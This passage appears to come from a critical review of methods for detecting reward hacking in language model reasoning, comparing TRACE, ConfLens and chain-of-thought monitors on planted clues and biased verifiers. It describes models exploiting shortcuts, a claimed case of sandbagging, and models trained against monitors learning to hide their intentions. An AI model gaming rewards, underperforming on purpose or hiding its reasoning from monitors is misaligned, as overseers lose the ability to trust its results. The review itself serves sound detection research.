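| Code, biased verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

ConfLens is about as accurate as TRACE in mathematics and somewhat more accurate in code. It is also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Results for two other small models were broadly similar.

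The comparison with the monitor is not quite even, because the experimenters chose the thresholds for ConfLens and TRACE on labelled examples to maximise F1, while the monitor only gave a verdict. F1 also depends on how common shortcuts are. If half the answers were shortcuts, flagging every answer would score 0.67, so an F1 of 0.63 may mean very little. A more informative measure, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a method ranks a random shortcut above a random genuine answer. On this measure, ConfLens scored 0.64 for code with the professor's hint and 0.87 for mathematics with the answer in the prompt. For mathematics with the biased verifier, the paper gives 0.928 in one table and 0.904 in another.

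The figures for TRACE may also be unreliable. In all three mathematics settings, they match to three decimal places the figures for a different method, which measures how often sampled answers agree. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same calculation may have produced both sets.

Measuring only the first token is a weakness for long answers. Many programming answers begin with a bracket or a quotation mark, and a model can assign that character a high probability even when it can't predict what follows.

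Asking the model for its confidence worked badly. When it judged whether its partial trace would lead to a passing answer, it usually reported less confidence for shortcuts than for genuine solutions. The paper interprets this as sandbagging, or deliberately understating its ability, but the low ratings may have been accurate. The model was told to assess whether the reasoning so far was sound, and its reasoning was probably worse for shortcuts, which by the paper's definition occur on problems that the model fails without the clue.

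The experimenters also used ConfLens to correct reward models, which tended to accept plausible shortcuts. When they added a warning to flagged responses, the share of accepted answers that did not depend on the clue rose by about 8%, and accuracy did not fall. They did not train a model with the corrected scores, so it is unclear whether the warnings would prevent shortcuts or just teach the model to avoid being flagged.

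### Early answers without a shortcut

A model can also answer early because the problem is easy. Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks that require the model to reason in the trace. They noticed that models relied less on the trace after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers, and they suspect the models were guessing. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) treats a small set of possible answers as itself a loophole.

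Image rating is a clearer case of a model answering early without using a shortcut. In experiments without planted cues, Li and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning trace with its trace for another image. The correlation between the original 7-billion-parameter model's ratings and human ratings dropped from 0.60 to 0.05. After reinforcement learning, the correlation dropped only from 0.89 to 0.81, and replacing the trace with filler made no difference. The trained model took most of its rating directly from the image, as it was supposed to, but TRACE would probably still give it a high score.

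Memorised answers create a similar problem. A model that saw a benchmark problem in pretraining may answer it immediately, even when the prompt contains no clue. This could reasonably count as a shortcut, but removing a clue or repairing the verifier would not fix it. Answering early is also different from writing an invalid trace before a correct answer, as the models trained on arithmetic stories sometimes did.

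Some models reach the answer without a shortcut and then keep checking it. If the solver in the invented example had finished in the first quarter of its trace, its pass rate would be 0.05 at 0% and 0.9 at each of the four later cutoffs. The area would be 0.79, not far below the shortcut user's 0.89. The reward at 0% would still separate them clearly, so it helps to look at the whole curve. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much training raises the score on clean questions and adjusting the threshold for that increase, but they have not tested this. Where the clue is known, comparing the curves for the same problem with and without it would also control for difficulty and memory.

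### Finding a trustworthy reference model

The threshold also depends on the original model being free of shortcuts. If it already follows clues, its average score will be high, and TRACE will miss more of the trained model's shortcuts. The untrained models that followed the professor's hint and the image model that followed the preliminary rating show that an original model can already follow clues.

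Wang and colleagues leave to future work two suggestions: setting the threshold on a small set of problems known to have no loophole, or using a percentile of the scores instead of the average. ConfLens does not need the original model, but its published thresholds rely on labelled shortcuts, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have. Outsiders studying a closed model usually have neither the earlier version nor the full trace, so they can remove a suspected clue but cannot run TRACE.

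### Shortcuts that take work

TRACE assumes that the shortcut is easier than the task. To see what happens as the shortcut gets harder, Wang and colleagues disguised the answer in the prompt as a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The models took longer to learn to use these clues, but eventually earned almost the maximum reward with all of them.

They tested only monitors on these models. The 72-billion-parameter monitor missed the direct clues but caught the harder ones, because the models had to write out a calculation to use them. So the two approaches may complement each other, with TRACE catching quick shortcuts that the model doesn't write out and monitors catching those that take many written steps. A shortcut of the second kind could escape both if its steps look like ordinary working. For shortcuts that need some written steps, Wang and colleagues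 suggest asking the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of answering at once, but this is also untested.

Tests that change the clue or the verifier do not depend on how much effort the shortcut takes. A wrong clue misleads a model that relies on it, even if using the clue takes many steps. In programming, a strict checker rejects a manipulated test result however long the manipulation took.

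Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would backfire, because the model could keep the shortcut and learn to produce a passing answer only after the full trace. They have not tested this, but they cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor learned to hide their intentions from it.
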